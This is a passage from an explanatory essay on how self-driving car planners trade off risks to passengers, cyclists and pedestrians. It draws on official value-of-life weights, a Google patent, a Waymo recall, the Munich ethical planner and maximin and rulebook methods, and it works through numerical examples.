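Defenders of weights reply that designers who refuse to state a trade-off still make one. Suppose that driving on a certain street at 25 mph instead of 30 would add five seconds to each trip and prevent one death in 200 million trips. The delay per death prevented is a billion seconds, or about 278,000 hours. An operator that keeps its cars at 30 mph is in effect treating a life as worth less than that delay, even if nobody did the calculation. At $20 an hour, the delay costs $5.6 million, well under half the official value of a life. A strict priority order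 that ranks safety above travel time also implies a trade-off, because it would make the car crawl everywhere.

This reply is convincing about routine driving, where some exchange rate is unavoidable. It does not show that the department's rate is right, or that the rate used to choose a speed must also apply in an emergency. Someone who agrees with Scanlon could accept tiny risks of death to avoid delay and bruises, but refuse to count those lesser harms once a particular person faces a large risk. A designer could implement that view with Wongpiromsarn's thresholds for cars, but would still have to decide where a tiny risk becomes a large one, and that choice also trades lives against convenience.

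Official weights also change. The department valued a life at $5.8 million in 2008, according to its *Revised Departmental Guidance* (2011). Because injuries are valued as fixed fractions of a life, raising the value of a life doesn't change how injuries weigh against deaths, but it makes both count for more against property damage. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods, adopted guidance that valued the life of anyone under 18 at twice an adult's. This brought a child's value to as much as $26 million, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* (2026). The commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist Kip Viscusi, who had told it that the approach had "no sound rationale". The guidance never applied to cars, but a car that used the doubled weight would accept almost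 twice the risk of killing an adult cyclist to spare a child.

### Risk magnitudes in a Google patent

Companies rarely publish the weights in their driving software. One set appears in a patent that Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, applied for in 2012. Teller and Lombrozo (2014), in *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle*, describe a car that moves in order to see better. In their example it has stopped behind a large truck that partly hides a traffic light, and it considers pulling into the left-hand lane for a clearer view. The car multiplies the "risk magnitude" of each bad event by its probability:

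| Bad event | Risk magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The camera loses its present view | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Another sensor loses information | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
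| The car can no longer make a planned right turn | 50 | 100% or 0% | 50 or 0 |

Knowing the state of the light is worth 100 points. The car has a 60% chance of reading it correctly from behind the truck and a 90% chance from the other lane, so moving gains 30 points. If no right turn is planned, the penalties total 8. The resulting score of 22 is above the example's threshold of 10, so the car changes lanes. If a right turn is planned, the penalties total 58 and the car stays in its lane.

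A pedestrian therefore counts for 2,000 missed turns. Even a weight that large can be low once it is multiplied by the probability of a collision. With no turn planned, the car would still change lanes for a better view of a traffic light if the chance of hitting a pedestrian were just under 0.013%, or about 1 in 7,700. If 100,000 points stand for the $660,000 harm of hitting someone at 20 mph, a point is worth $6.60 and a missed turn $330, which is a lot for a few minutes' detour.

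Hitting a pedestrian also has the same magnitude at every speed, so a bruise and a death count equally. Teller and Lombrozo let designers count almost anything else that people dislike, including annoyance to passengers in the car or in other vehicles. They suggest a higher magnitude for hitting a police car or an ambulance than for hitting other vehicles, but give no reason. The example does not include animals or roadside property.

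One alternative formula in the patent seems to have its sign reversed. It subtracts the risk after the move from the risk before it and calls the result the cost of moving, which would penalise the car for moving somewhere safer. A continuation of the patent, granted to Google in 2015, adds a risk limit that depends on how much the car expects to learn. If a move exceeds the limit, the car modifies the move, for example by making a smaller change of position, and calculates again.

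Teller and Lombrozo call the details of the example illustrative, and the patent is not evidence that Google's cars ever used these numbers. It does show that engineers were putting injury, inconvenience and information on one scale years before robotaxis carried paying passengers.

### A pole with a low damage score

A safety recall gives a glimpse of a severity score in a working robotaxi. On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona, when it drove into a wooden utility pole. Nobody was hurt, and the car suffered some damage. Waymo recalled the software in all 672 of its driverless-capable vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which it filed with NHTSA on 10 June, lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision to occur:

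1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface.
2. The perception system gave the pole a "low damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover.
4. Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer away.

Waymo does not define the score in the filing. The score presumably estimates how much damage a collision with the object would do. A car needs some estimate of this kind, because braking hard for every drifting bag or fallen leaf would endanger the traffic behind it. Waymo also does not say whether the software recognised the pole and scored it wrongly, or mistook it for something softer. In either case, the ranking of options may have worked as designed, because driving into a pole can rank as the best way to finish pulling over if the pole is scored as almost harmless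 to hit.

The fourth condition suggests that the pole itself counted for little, since a single dustbin beside it might have kept the car away. It may also help explain why testing did not reveal the fault, as poles often stand behind kerbs or next to other obstacles.

Waymo updated the software to improve the car's response to poles and similar permanent objects, but did not state in its filing whether this changed the damage score. It also added hard road edges around poles to its maps. All the affected vehicles had both updates by 6 June, four days before the company filed the report. The map edge works like a prohibition, keeping the car away from a pole regardless of the pole's damage score. It protects only objects that stay in their mapped positions, so it does not protect a cat under the car.

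## Combining risks to different people

A probability and a severity score give the expected harm to one person on one trajectory. A planner usually has to consider several people at once, so it needs a rule for turning their separate figures into one ranking. Suppose a car has five trajectories open to it, and each puts its passenger, a cyclist and a pedestrian at some risk. The illustrative figures below are in thousandths of a death:

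| Trajectory | Passenger | Cyclist | Pedestrian | Total | Highest | Average gap between two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 1 | 11 | 9 | 5.3 |
| B | 2 | 7 | 3 | 12 | 7 | 3.3 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 | 5 | 0.7 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| E | 12 | 3 | 0 | 15 | 12 | 8 |

Five common rules pick five different trajectories:

- The smallest total picks A.
- Maximin picks C, because the person most at risk there faces 5, less than on any other trajectory.
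- Equal shares picks D.
- A cap of 8 on anyone's risk excludes A and E. The planner needs another rule to choose among the rest, and B has the smallest total of those.
- A fixed order that protects pedestrians first, then cyclists, then passengers, picks E.

Trajectory D is worse than C for all three people, so choosing it because it is more equal would benefit nobody. Philosophers call this "levelling down", and it is the usual objection to relying on equality alone.

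The fixed order is a strict priority order applied to people instead of norms. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) describes a 2020 planner by Wang and colleagues that ranks road users and reduces the risk of colliding with each in turn. According to LexBlog, Google's car avoided pedestrians and cyclists first, then other vehicles, then fixed objects. This order protects pedestrians and cyclists, but it ignores how much risk it adds for anyone ranked lower. A car using this order would still choose E, with a risk of 12 to its passenger, even if C exposed the pedestrian to a risk of only 0.001. Thresholds like Wongpiromsarn's would prevent this by treating very small risks as ties.

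### A planner that mixes the rules

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, combine several of these rules. Their planner, which they built at the Technical University of Munich and released as open-source software, repeats four steps as it drives:

1. It generates many trajectories and calculates every road user's risk on each.
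2. It sorts the trajectories into four validity levels, partly by whether they keep risk below a cap.
3. It calculates a cost for each trajectory in the highest level that has any.
4. It follows the cheapest one until the next time step.

To find the probability of a collision, a neural network predicts where each road user will go, as a normal distribution around the most likely path. Severity depends on each party's delta-v, or change in speed. For road user A hit by road user B, with masses m, speeds v and an angle α between their directions,

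Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α).

The square root is the speed at which the two approach each other, and the fraction in front gives the lighter party the larger share of that speed. If a 1,500-kg car at 10 metres per second hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by 9.4 metres per second and the car's by 0.6. An injury risk function then converts delta-v and the point of impact into a harm value between 0 and 1. Geisslinger and colleagues used American crash records to fit one curve for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists.

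The harm figure is the chance of a serious injury or worse. It leaves out property damage and personal characteristics such as age and sex. The team also declined to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, so a serious injury counts as much as a death, unlike on the U.S. Department of Transportation's scale.

The chances of hitting the same cyclist at successive moments are not independent, so the planner can't simply add them up. Instead, it takes the highest value of probability times harm over the whole trajectory. This avoids double counting, but driving close beside a cyclist for ten seconds then scores the same as a one-second pass with the same peak risk.

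The planner rejects trajectories that exceed the cap, which the team calls the maximum acceptable risk, if any other trajectory stays within it. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the cap and staying behind would not, the car stays behind. If every trajectory exceeds it, the planner moves down a validity level and chooses one based on risk alone, ignoring comfort and progress. Geisslinger and colleagues do not propose a value for the cap, and they think society should decide how much risk to accept in exchange for mobility.

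### The cost function

The risk part of the cost has four terms:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

- J_B, the "Bayes" term, is the average risk across all road users. For a given group of people, it ranks trajectories in the same order as the total.
- J_E, the equality term, is the average difference in risk between two road users.
- J_M, the maximin term, is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1. With γ = 2, a harm of 0.9 counts as 0.81 and a harm of 0.1 as only 0.01.
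- J_R, the responsibility term, adds up each person's risk multiplied by their share of responsibility for it, from 0 to just under 1. Subtracting it makes the planner give less weight to people who created the danger.

The planner assigns responsibility to road users who broke traffic rules, brought a heavy motor vehicle onto the road, or had room to avoid the collision, as the rear driver does in a rear-end crash.

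The published formula has J_B where J_R should be, which would cancel the first term, but the explanation beside it makes clear that J_R was intended. A second problem is that J_B is divided by the number of road users but J_R, as printed, is not. With five road users, each person's risk has a weight of 0.2 in J_B. If one of them is 30% responsible, J_R subtracts 0.3, leaving a weight of −0.1, so these two terms would reward the planner for endangering that person. Geisslinger and colleagues say that their weighting rules this out, which is true if J_R is also divided by the number of road users, as they probably intended.

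The equality term has a similar fault when every principle has the same weight, as in the team's tests. Suppose two people face risks of 10 and 2. The average is 6 and the gap is 8, for a cost of 14. If the second person's risk rises to 6, the average is 8 and the gap is 4, for a cost of 12. The planner would score this as an improvement, although one person is worse off and nobody is better off. With any number of road users, raising the safest person's risk lowers the sum of the two terms whenever w_E is more than half of w_B. The maximin term doesn't correct this, because it ignores probability. To avoid levelling down, a designer therefore has to keep w_E below half of w_B.

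This fault does not affect every choice. In the opening table, the average risk plus the average gap is 5.3 for C, 6.0 for D, 7.3 for B, 9.0 for A and 13.0 for E, so C ranks best under equal weights, as it does under maximin.

### What the simulations showed

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner through 2,000 simulated traffic scenes, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" version that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard version that ignored risk. Most risks were close to zero in all three versions, so they looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users.

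Both versions that considered risk put everyone at lower risk than the standard planner did. Compared with the selfish version, the ethical version put other road users at much lower risk and the car at about the same risk or slightly higher. Pedestrians and cyclists saw the largest drop in risk, which was more than the increase for the car, but they still faced more risk than people in vehicles.

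The simulated crashes support this less clearly, because total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish versions. The team attributes the mismatch between estimated risk and simulated harm to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The ethical planner shifted risk as measured by its own model, but the simulations don't show that it would injure fewer pedestrians than a selfish planner.

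The other road users in the simulations followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the team left the responsibility term out of the test. The risk model covered only uncertainty about where others would go, not the chance that the car had failed to see someone.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2023 comment by Kirchmair and Paulo, in which they objected that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. Trajectories C and D show how equality and maximin can conflict. A weighted sum still gives an answer in such cases, but the weights determine that answer.

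### Training a car on rare dangers

Li and Okhrin used the same harm formula and the same average, equality and maximin terms to train a driving program by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards and penalties. The program earns rewards for progress and smooth driving. It must also keep its expected ethical cost over a drive below a set limit, with later moments counting for less.

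Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so a program trained on all its experience equally learns little from them. Li and Okhrin's program, EthicAR, stores its past experiences and replays most often those where its predictions of reward or cost were furthest off. It shifts the emphasis between the two kinds of error as training goes on. They trained it on 1,300 traffic scenes from a public Waymo dataset and tested it on 75 others. With the strictest cost limit, 0.6, the average risks were:

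| Version | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no risk cost | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Ethical, without the special replay | 0.049 | 0.165 |
| Selfish | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical | 0.029 | 0.071 |

The ethical version was safer for the car than the selfish one, perhaps because leaving others more room also leaves the car more room, but not at every limit. With the loosest limit, 1.0, the selfish car faced a risk of 0.025 and the ethical one 0.031. The figures also varied widely between scenes. At the strictest limit, the standard deviation of the risk to others was 0.074 for the ethical version and 0.070 for the selfish one, both more than twice the difference between their averages. The ethical version's improvement over the standard version is much clearer.

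In one scene, the car followed a cyclist along a two-way road with a queue in the oncoming lane. The standard version tried to overtake through a narrow gap, while the ethical version stayed behind. In another, a vehicle turned into the car's path from a side road. The standard version, which had the right of way, hit the vehicle, but the ethical version gave way.

Li and Okhrin describe their cost as treating all road users equally, but their reward deducts 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and 10 for hitting a vehicle. Some of the protection for cyclists may come from that difference. The cost limit applies to an average over many drives, so the program can meet it while occasionally putting one person in great danger.

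### Whose estimate of the risk

Tolksdorf and colleagues ask whose point of view the planner should use to calculate risk. For example, a self-driving car might overtake another vehicle through that driver's blind spot and cut in ahead. The car's planner may correctly rate the manoeuvre as safe because it can take the car's planned path into account, but the other driver, who didn't see it coming, would rate it as dangerous.

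One planner can minimise three different costs. The egoistic cost is the risk from the car's viewpoint. The altruistic cost is the risk from the viewpoint of each of the other road users, based on the car's estimate of how predictable its own movements are to them. The collective cost is the average of the two. The planner has no equality or maximin term, so it follows a smallest-total rule with more than one viewpoint.

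The team tested the planner in 683 simulated scenes: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where lanes merged and 65 recorded on an American motorway. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one lowered the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%, depending on how uncertain they were about the car, and raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic planner produced the highest overall risk of the three because it exposed the car to a lot of danger without consistently protecting the others much better.

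The collective planner was more cautious only in some situations. It merged into a narrow gap between two vehicles when others could predict its movements well, but otherwise slowed down and took a larger gap further back. At T-junctions it tended to let an approaching vehicle pass before turning, whereas the egoistic planner turned first.

These percentages do not count collisions. Two drivers assign different probabilities to the same crash only because they know different things. A surprised driver may brake or swerve and create a real danger, but the other vehicles in these simulations never reacted. Tolksdorf and colleagues also set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models that could estimate it are still at an early stage. The results show that a car can take other people's likely alarm into account with a modest disadvantage to itself. Testing whether this prevents injuries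 would require simulated drivers who react.

The Munich planner's harm formula gives the cyclist and the car very different speed changes in a crash, though it leaves out what the cyclist knows about the car. Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the planner accounts for no difference in risk between the two parties.

### Leben's case for maximin

A well-known philosophical argument for maximin comes from John Rawls. In 1971 he proposed that fair principles for a society are the ones people would agree to in an "original position", where nobody knows which place in that society they will occupy. He argued that people choosing this way would make the worst place as good as possible. *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Leben, 2017) applies this argument to crashes. The car estimates each person's probability of survival under each action, then takes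 the action that a self-interested person would accept without knowing whether they would be a passenger or a pedestrian. According to Leben, this is the action with the highest minimum probability of survival.

If two actions tie on the lowest probability of survival, the car compares the next-lowest, and so on. Philosophers call this version *leximin*. Under it, the number of people at risk can affect the choice. Suppose the car must kill either one person or five others. The lowest probability of survival is 0 either way. The next-lowest is also 0 if the car kills the five, but it is 1 if the car kills the single person, so the car spares the five.

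Maximin is most attractive when minimizing total risk would put nearly all the danger on one person. Suppose swerving gives a cyclist a 40% chance of death, and braking gives each of ten bus passengers a 5% chance. Swerving has the smaller total, at 0.4 expected deaths against 0.5. But the cyclist can object that braking would have exposed no one to a risk above 5%, and under maximin the car would brake for that reason.

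The philosopher Geoff Keeling rejected Leben's algorithm in 2018. Different numbers bring out the difficulty. Suppose a car can either swerve or brake, and these are the chances of survival for a pedestrian and ten bus passengers:

| Action | Pedestrian | Each of ten passengers | Expected deaths | Average chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 50% | 99% | 0.60 | 94.5% |
| Brake | 51% | 51% | 5.39 | 51% |

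A car using maximin brakes, because the lowest chance of survival is then 51% instead of 50%. This improves one person's chances by one percentage point but adds nearly five expected deaths.

It is also hard to believe that people in the original position would choose by maximin. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the eleven has a 94.5% chance of survival if the car swerves and 51% if it brakes. One of Keeling's arguments relies on a standard axiom of rational choice, the Archimedean property. If you prefer A to B and B to C, you would rather have A with some small enough risk of C than B for certain. People accept such gambles whenever they cross a road to buy lunch. A maximin chooser would refuse them, and would want the car to brake even if the bus held a billion passengers and the chance of being the pedestrian was one in a billion.

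Keeling also points out that Rawls's theory distributes "primary goods", such as rights and income, which people want whatever their plans. Survival is plausibly a primary good, but a probability of survival is only a chance of getting that good, and is not obviously a good itself. If the people in the original position considered survival alone, the worst outcome of either action would be death, so they could not use maximin to choose between the actions.

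Rawls recommended maximin only under certain conditions. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence*, which is critical of Rawls, quotes two of them: the chooser cares little about gains above the minimum, and the alternatives have outcomes that "one can hardly accept". In the bus case, the gain above the minimum is the difference between a 51% and a 99% chance of living, and the unacceptable outcome is possible whichever option is chosen.

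Keeling's objections count against maximin as a complete rule, but they don't answer the cyclist's complaint. One compromise is to give extra weight to high risks, for example by squaring each person's risk before adding. In the case of the cyclist and the bus, swerving scores 0.16 and braking 0.025, so the car brakes. In the table above, swerving scores 0.251 and braking 2.64, so the car swerves. Raising someone's risk never improves an option's score under this rule, as it can with the equality term in the Munich planner. However, the rule gives very little weight to small risks to large numbers of people. A thousand people who each face a 0.1% risk of death, or one expected death in total, count the same as one person who faces a risk of about 3.2%.

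### Fewer deaths, all of them children

Judging by the total harm can also seem wrong when the total covers a whole country. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman imagines that every American car becomes autonomous overnight and annual road deaths fall from about 40,000 to 10,000. But everyone killed is a child in a marked crosswalk in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Judged only by the number of deaths, this is a great success. Koopman expects the public would see only the dead children, and for good reason.

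People might object to the example because the victims are young, the cars break the law, and the risk falls on one group. The last reason matters less than it seems, because everyone is a child for a while. With about 50 million schoolchildren, each would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being killed each year, compared with about 1 in 8,500 for the average American now, so maximin applied year by year would probably reject the change. But over 13 years of school the risk comes to about 1 in 385, which is lower than the lifetime risk of about 1 in 108 on today's roads. Someone in the original position who thought about a whole life would therefore have reason to choose the new roads. Any objection has to rest mainly on how young the victims are and on the reckless driving that kills them.

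Koopman's other example is a better test of whether to judge by total deaths. In it, wealthy people ride in robotaxis at no risk of death, while the risk to pedestrians who can't afford them triples. Li and Okhrin cite 7,522 American pedestrian deaths in 2022. If that number tripled and all other road deaths stopped, total deaths would fall from about 40,000 to about 22,600, but about 15,000 more pedestrians would die each year. These risks would not even out over a lifetime, because many pedestrians would never become passengers.

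Koopman concludes that risks should not be combined into a single weighted total, because greater safety for one group could then outweigh harm to another. He proposes a set of limits that a fleet must meet together. It should do no more harm overall than comparable human-driven vehicles, cause no substantial increase in risk to any identifiable group of road users, and obey the rules of the road unless there is a good reason not to. These limits apply to the whole fleet, while the Munich planner's cap applies to one manoeuvre at a time. A fleet could stay under that cap on every trip and still impose most of its small risks on the same people. Detecting this requires records of who is harmed across the whole fleet.

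### Risk and lane position

A car's position in its lane can create such a pattern even when there is no emergency. Goodall (2017), in *Risk Management*, gives the example of a 1.8-metre-wide car in a 3.5-metre lane, which leaves 1.7 metres to divide between the car's two sides.

Google patented a method for dividing this space. Dolgov and Urmson (2013), in *Controlling vehicle lateral lane positioning*, describe a car that predicts when it will be alongside each nearby object and sets a desired gap for each. It then weights the gaps and adjusts its path. Between a lorry and a small car, it moves towards the small car because, Dolgov and Urmson say, lorries may wobble. It leaves cyclists, motorcyclists and pedestrians a wide gap because a collision with them would be more severe.

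Dolgov and Urmson do not apply the point about severity to people in small cars. The Munich planner's formula shows what it would imply. Suppose a two-tonne robotaxi collides with each neighbour at a relative speed of 10 metres per second:

| Neighbour | Neighbour's change in speed | Robotaxi's change in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Small car, 1 tonne | 6.7 m/s | 3.3 m/s |
| Lorry, 20 tonnes | 0.9 m/s | 9.1 m/s |

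A real sideswipe would change the speeds less, but the heavier vehicle would still fare better. Moving away from the lorry and towards the small car mainly protects the robotaxi's passengers and endangers the people in the small car. Minimising total risk may still favour the move, since a wobbling lorry is more likely to hit something and a collision with it would severely jolt the robotaxi's passengers. Maximin might not favour the move if it leaves someone in the small car as the person most at risk. A planner that put the robotaxi's own passengers first would make the move in either case, so an observer could not tell from the robotaxi's path which rule it was following.

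When the road is too narrow for both desired gaps, the car in the patent can keep one gap and give up the other, drive down the middle and fall short on both, or give priority to one neighbour, such as a motorcycle over a small car. Driving down the middle resembles equal shares, though equal shortfalls in distance are not equal risks. Giving the motorcycle priority follows a fixed order of road users. Dolgov and Urmson also allow the gap to a pedestrian to be a hard constraint, which the car may not break to make the trip faster.

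Goodall argues that engineers should estimate the probabilities in such decisions, and that elected officials, regulators and juries should decide how much each harm counts. In the patent, the gaps could come from observed human driving, experience or traffic guidelines. Copying human drivers would also copy how they divide risk between themselves and others.

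## One emergency ranked by five methods

Even when everyone accepts the engineers' estimates, the methods described so far can choose different manoeuvres. In this invented case, a pedestrian steps out in front of a car that has one passenger and cannot stop in time. Severity runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means death. The car has three options:

- A, brake in lane. The car has a 0.8 chance of hitting the pedestrian, with a severity of 0.25.
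- B, cross the double line. The car has a 0.2 chance of colliding with an oncoming van, with a severity of 0.5 for the car's passenger and 0.3 for the van driver.
- C, mount the pavement. Ten people are standing there, and the car has a 0.1 chance of hitting each of them, with a severity of 0.3.

The expected harm is therefore 0.20 for the pedestrian in A, 0.10 for the passenger and 0.06 for the van driver in B, and 0.03 for each of the ten people in C. Five methods compare the options as follows:

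| Method | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravest principle first | People | People, double line | People, pavement | A |
| Rulebook, at-fault harm first | 0 | 0.16 | 0.30 | A |
| Rulebook, harm outside the car first | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.30 | B |
| Smallest total | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.30 | B |
| Maximin | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.03 | C |

An ordering like Ethan's labels all three options as risking people, so they tie at the top. Braking wins because it breaks no other rule, although it has the highest chance of hitting someone. Under the first rulebook, the car also brakes, because the rulebook assumes that the pedestrian caused the danger by stepping out and that the car would therefore be at fault only in B and C. The second rulebook uses the same format and estimates but puts people outside the car ahead of the passenger, so the car crosses the line.

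Choosing the option with the smallest total also gives B, but by a narrow margin. The total for A is 0.8 times the severity of the harm to the pedestrian, so it falls below B's total of 0.16 if that severity is below 0.20. If severity rises with the energy of the impact, hitting the pedestrian at just under 18 mph instead of 20 would change the choice from swerving to braking.

Maximin picks C, the option with the largest total harm, because C spreads that harm over ten people. As with the bus, adding more people at the same individual risk would not change its choice. The result also depends on what maximin compares. The Munich planner's maximin term ignores probability and would on its own pick A, where the worst possible injury is 0.25.

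### What each kind of ordering gives up

If the van is so far away that the chance of hitting it in B is one in a million, the car still takes A under the rulebook that puts at-fault harm first. Under strict priority, even the smallest reduction in at-fault harm outweighs any increase in harm ranked below it. The car would therefore accept a four-in-five chance of hitting the pedestrian to avoid a negligible risk to two other people.

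Engineers have met the same problem in ordinary driving. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, give an example in which one trajectory scores 3.005 on the more important rule and 100 on the less important one, while another scores 3.006 and 2. Under a strict order, the first trajectory ranks higher because of a difference of 0.001. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, warn that a car may stay where it is because moving off would slightly reduce its clearance from an object.

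A weighted sum avoids this but lets many small harms outweigh a grave one. On the U.S. Department of Transportation's scale, for example, 334 minor injuries outweigh a death. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological absolutism and risk*, report that many moral theorists, like Scanlon, reject such trade-offs and would always save a life rather than spare any number of people a mild headache.

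That view is clear when outcomes are certain, but a car has only probabilities to go on. Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that strict priority then risks becoming irrelevant, absurdly demanding or paradoxical. If only a certain death counts, the priority never applies in this emergency, because no outcome is certain. If any chance of death counts, the car can never drive, because every trip carries some risk. If only chances above a threshold count, two manoeuvres can each fall below it while a plan that contains both exceeds it.

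### Weights that reproduce a strict order

When each rule is simply kept or broken, a weighted sum can match a strict order exactly. The designer gives the lowest rule a weight of 1 and doubles the weight at each level above it. With four rules the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Breaking the top rule costs 8 and breaking the other three costs 7, so no combination of lesser breaches outweighs it. The same holds at every level, because

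1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ᵏ − 1.

Doubling is not enough if a level contains several rules, as Ethan's levels sometimes do. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, two breaches at the middle level count as much as one at the top. If an option can break up to n rules at each level, each level's weight has to be n + 1 times the weight of the level below.

When rules are graded, a sum with fixed weights can't always match a strict order, because a small enough difference in the top-ranked harm can be outweighed by a difference in a lower-ranked one. Suppose harm outside the car ranks above harm to the passenger. Option X has an expected harm of 0.10 outside and 0.50 inside, and option Y has 0.15 outside and 0.10 inside. A strict order picks X. A sum that multiplies outside harm by a weight W picks X only if 0.05 × W is more than 0.40, so W must exceed 8. If the options differed by only 0.001 in outside harm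 and the harm inside stayed the same, W would have to exceed 400.

*Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1954 result by the economist Gérard Debreu that no numerical score of any kind can reproduce a strict priority order over two continuous quantities. The score would need a separate stretch of the number line for each value of the first quantity, to fit all the values of the second. Each stretch would contain at least one fraction, but the first quantity has more possible values than there are fractions.

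Penlington and colleagues therefore change the weights during the search, so that lower-priority rules count for less and less. For any two trajectories, the weighted sum eventually agrees with the strict order, though no single set of weights works for every pair. They tested the method on 15 variants of a simulated traffic jam in which another vehicle cut in ahead of the car. Moving into the free lane was better under the rulebook, because arriving on time ranked above lane keeping. The new method changed lanes in 14 variants and did better under the rulebook in 13. A planner that handled the rules one level at a time stayed behind the traffic in all 15, probably because it settled on a plan before the lower-priority rules could lead it to a better one.

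### Veer's planner and its successors

Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied growing weights to driving. Their planner ranks trajectories by which rules they keep, and uses the degree of compliance only to break ties. For N rules, where rule 1 is the most important, a trajectory's reward is

R = Σ (aᴺ⁻ⁱ⁺¹ × kᵢ + ρᵢ / N), with a > 2.

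Here kᵢ is 1 if the trajectory keeps rule i and 0 if it breaks it. The degree of compliance, ρᵢ, lies between −a/2 and a/2 and is negative for a breach. With three rules and a = 2.01, keeping the top, second and third rules adds 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01 to the score. The top rule alone adds 2.07 more than the other two together. Average compliance can differ by at most 2.01 between trajectories, so it cannot reverse the order.

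The planner first compares 7,776 rough trajectories, built from six combinations of steering and acceleration, and keeps the one with the highest reward. It then improves that trajectory by small adjustments. This takes two optimisations per cycle, whereas Xiao and colleagues' method may need one for every combination of rules. Each cycle took about 0.08 to 0.13 seconds on a desktop computer.

In one set of simulations, the car came up behind a stationary vehicle. If the car could not stop, it crossed the dashed line into the next lane when that lane was free, and crossed the solid line to pass on the shoulder when another vehicle blocked the lane. If the car was going slowly enough to stop, it stopped and broke only the minimum-speed rule. The settings were the same in every case.

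The small adjustments require a smooth reward, so the planner replaces the jump between "broken" and "kept" with a steep curve, which weakens the guarantee. With the steepness Veer and colleagues use to illustrate the curve, a trajectory that barely keeps a rule (ρ = 0.01) earns 57% of that rule's reward, and one that barely breaks it (ρ = −0.01) earns 43%. The difference is small enough for a lower-priority rule to reverse the ranking of the two trajectories.

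The planner also treats everyone else's future path as known. In the emergency above, if it treated every possible collision as a breach, it would choose A for the same reason as Ethan. If it used only the most likely future, it would rank B above A, because the car usually misses the van. Veer and colleagues leave this uncertainty to future work.

*RuleFuser* (2024) uses the same reward with seven rules, ranked from avoiding collisions down to staying aligned with the planned route. It combines this reward with a planner that learns from human driving. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) also sets weights by level in a hierarchy, but uses them to train a driving program. If a drive ends in a collision, only the collision counts towards the reward at that moment. Abouelazm and colleagues object that turning a hierarchy into a single reward prevents a program from learning how each objective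 contributed.

Halder and colleagues extend the weights to graded rules by sorting violations into bins. In a simple example, a car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle. The collision rule has two levels, 0 and 1, lack of progress has seven, and leaving the lane has four. The score is

32 × collision + 4 × lack of progress + lane violation.

Passing the vehicle and returning to the lane scores 4 + 1 = 5. Staying in the lane and making little progress scores 20, and a trajectory that collides scores 48. Each rule has only a few levels, so the weights reproduce the strict order over the bins exactly.

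The team tested a version with 12 rules on 1,750 simulated traffic scenes. It took 0.38 seconds on average, during which a car at 30 mph travels about 5 metres. Solving the rules one level at a time took 4.9 seconds on average and found no solution in 51.3% of the scenes. Where both methods found a solution, the weighted one was nearly identical in quality.

### Treating small differences as ties

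Bins also keep most trivial differences from affecting a strict order. Halder and colleagues suggest that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h may be practically the same, whereas exceeding it by 10 km/h is much worse. If two trajectories fall into the same bin on one rule, their ranking depends on the next rule. But a tiny difference still matters if it crosses the edge of a bin.

Abouelazm and colleagues use a tolerance band, which treats two actions as tied on an objective if they differ by less than that objective's tolerance. Their program learns its estimates by trial and error, so small differences between actions are often noise. In a driving simulator, the program had fewer collisions and left the road less often than standard versions without the hierarchy.

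The width of the tolerance band can decide which option the car chooses. Under the rulebook that puts harm outside the car first, A and B differ by 0.14. With a tolerance of 0.05, B still ranks higher. With a tolerance of 0.15, they tie, so if the passenger's safety ranks next, the car chooses A, which means it brakes and hits the pedestrian.

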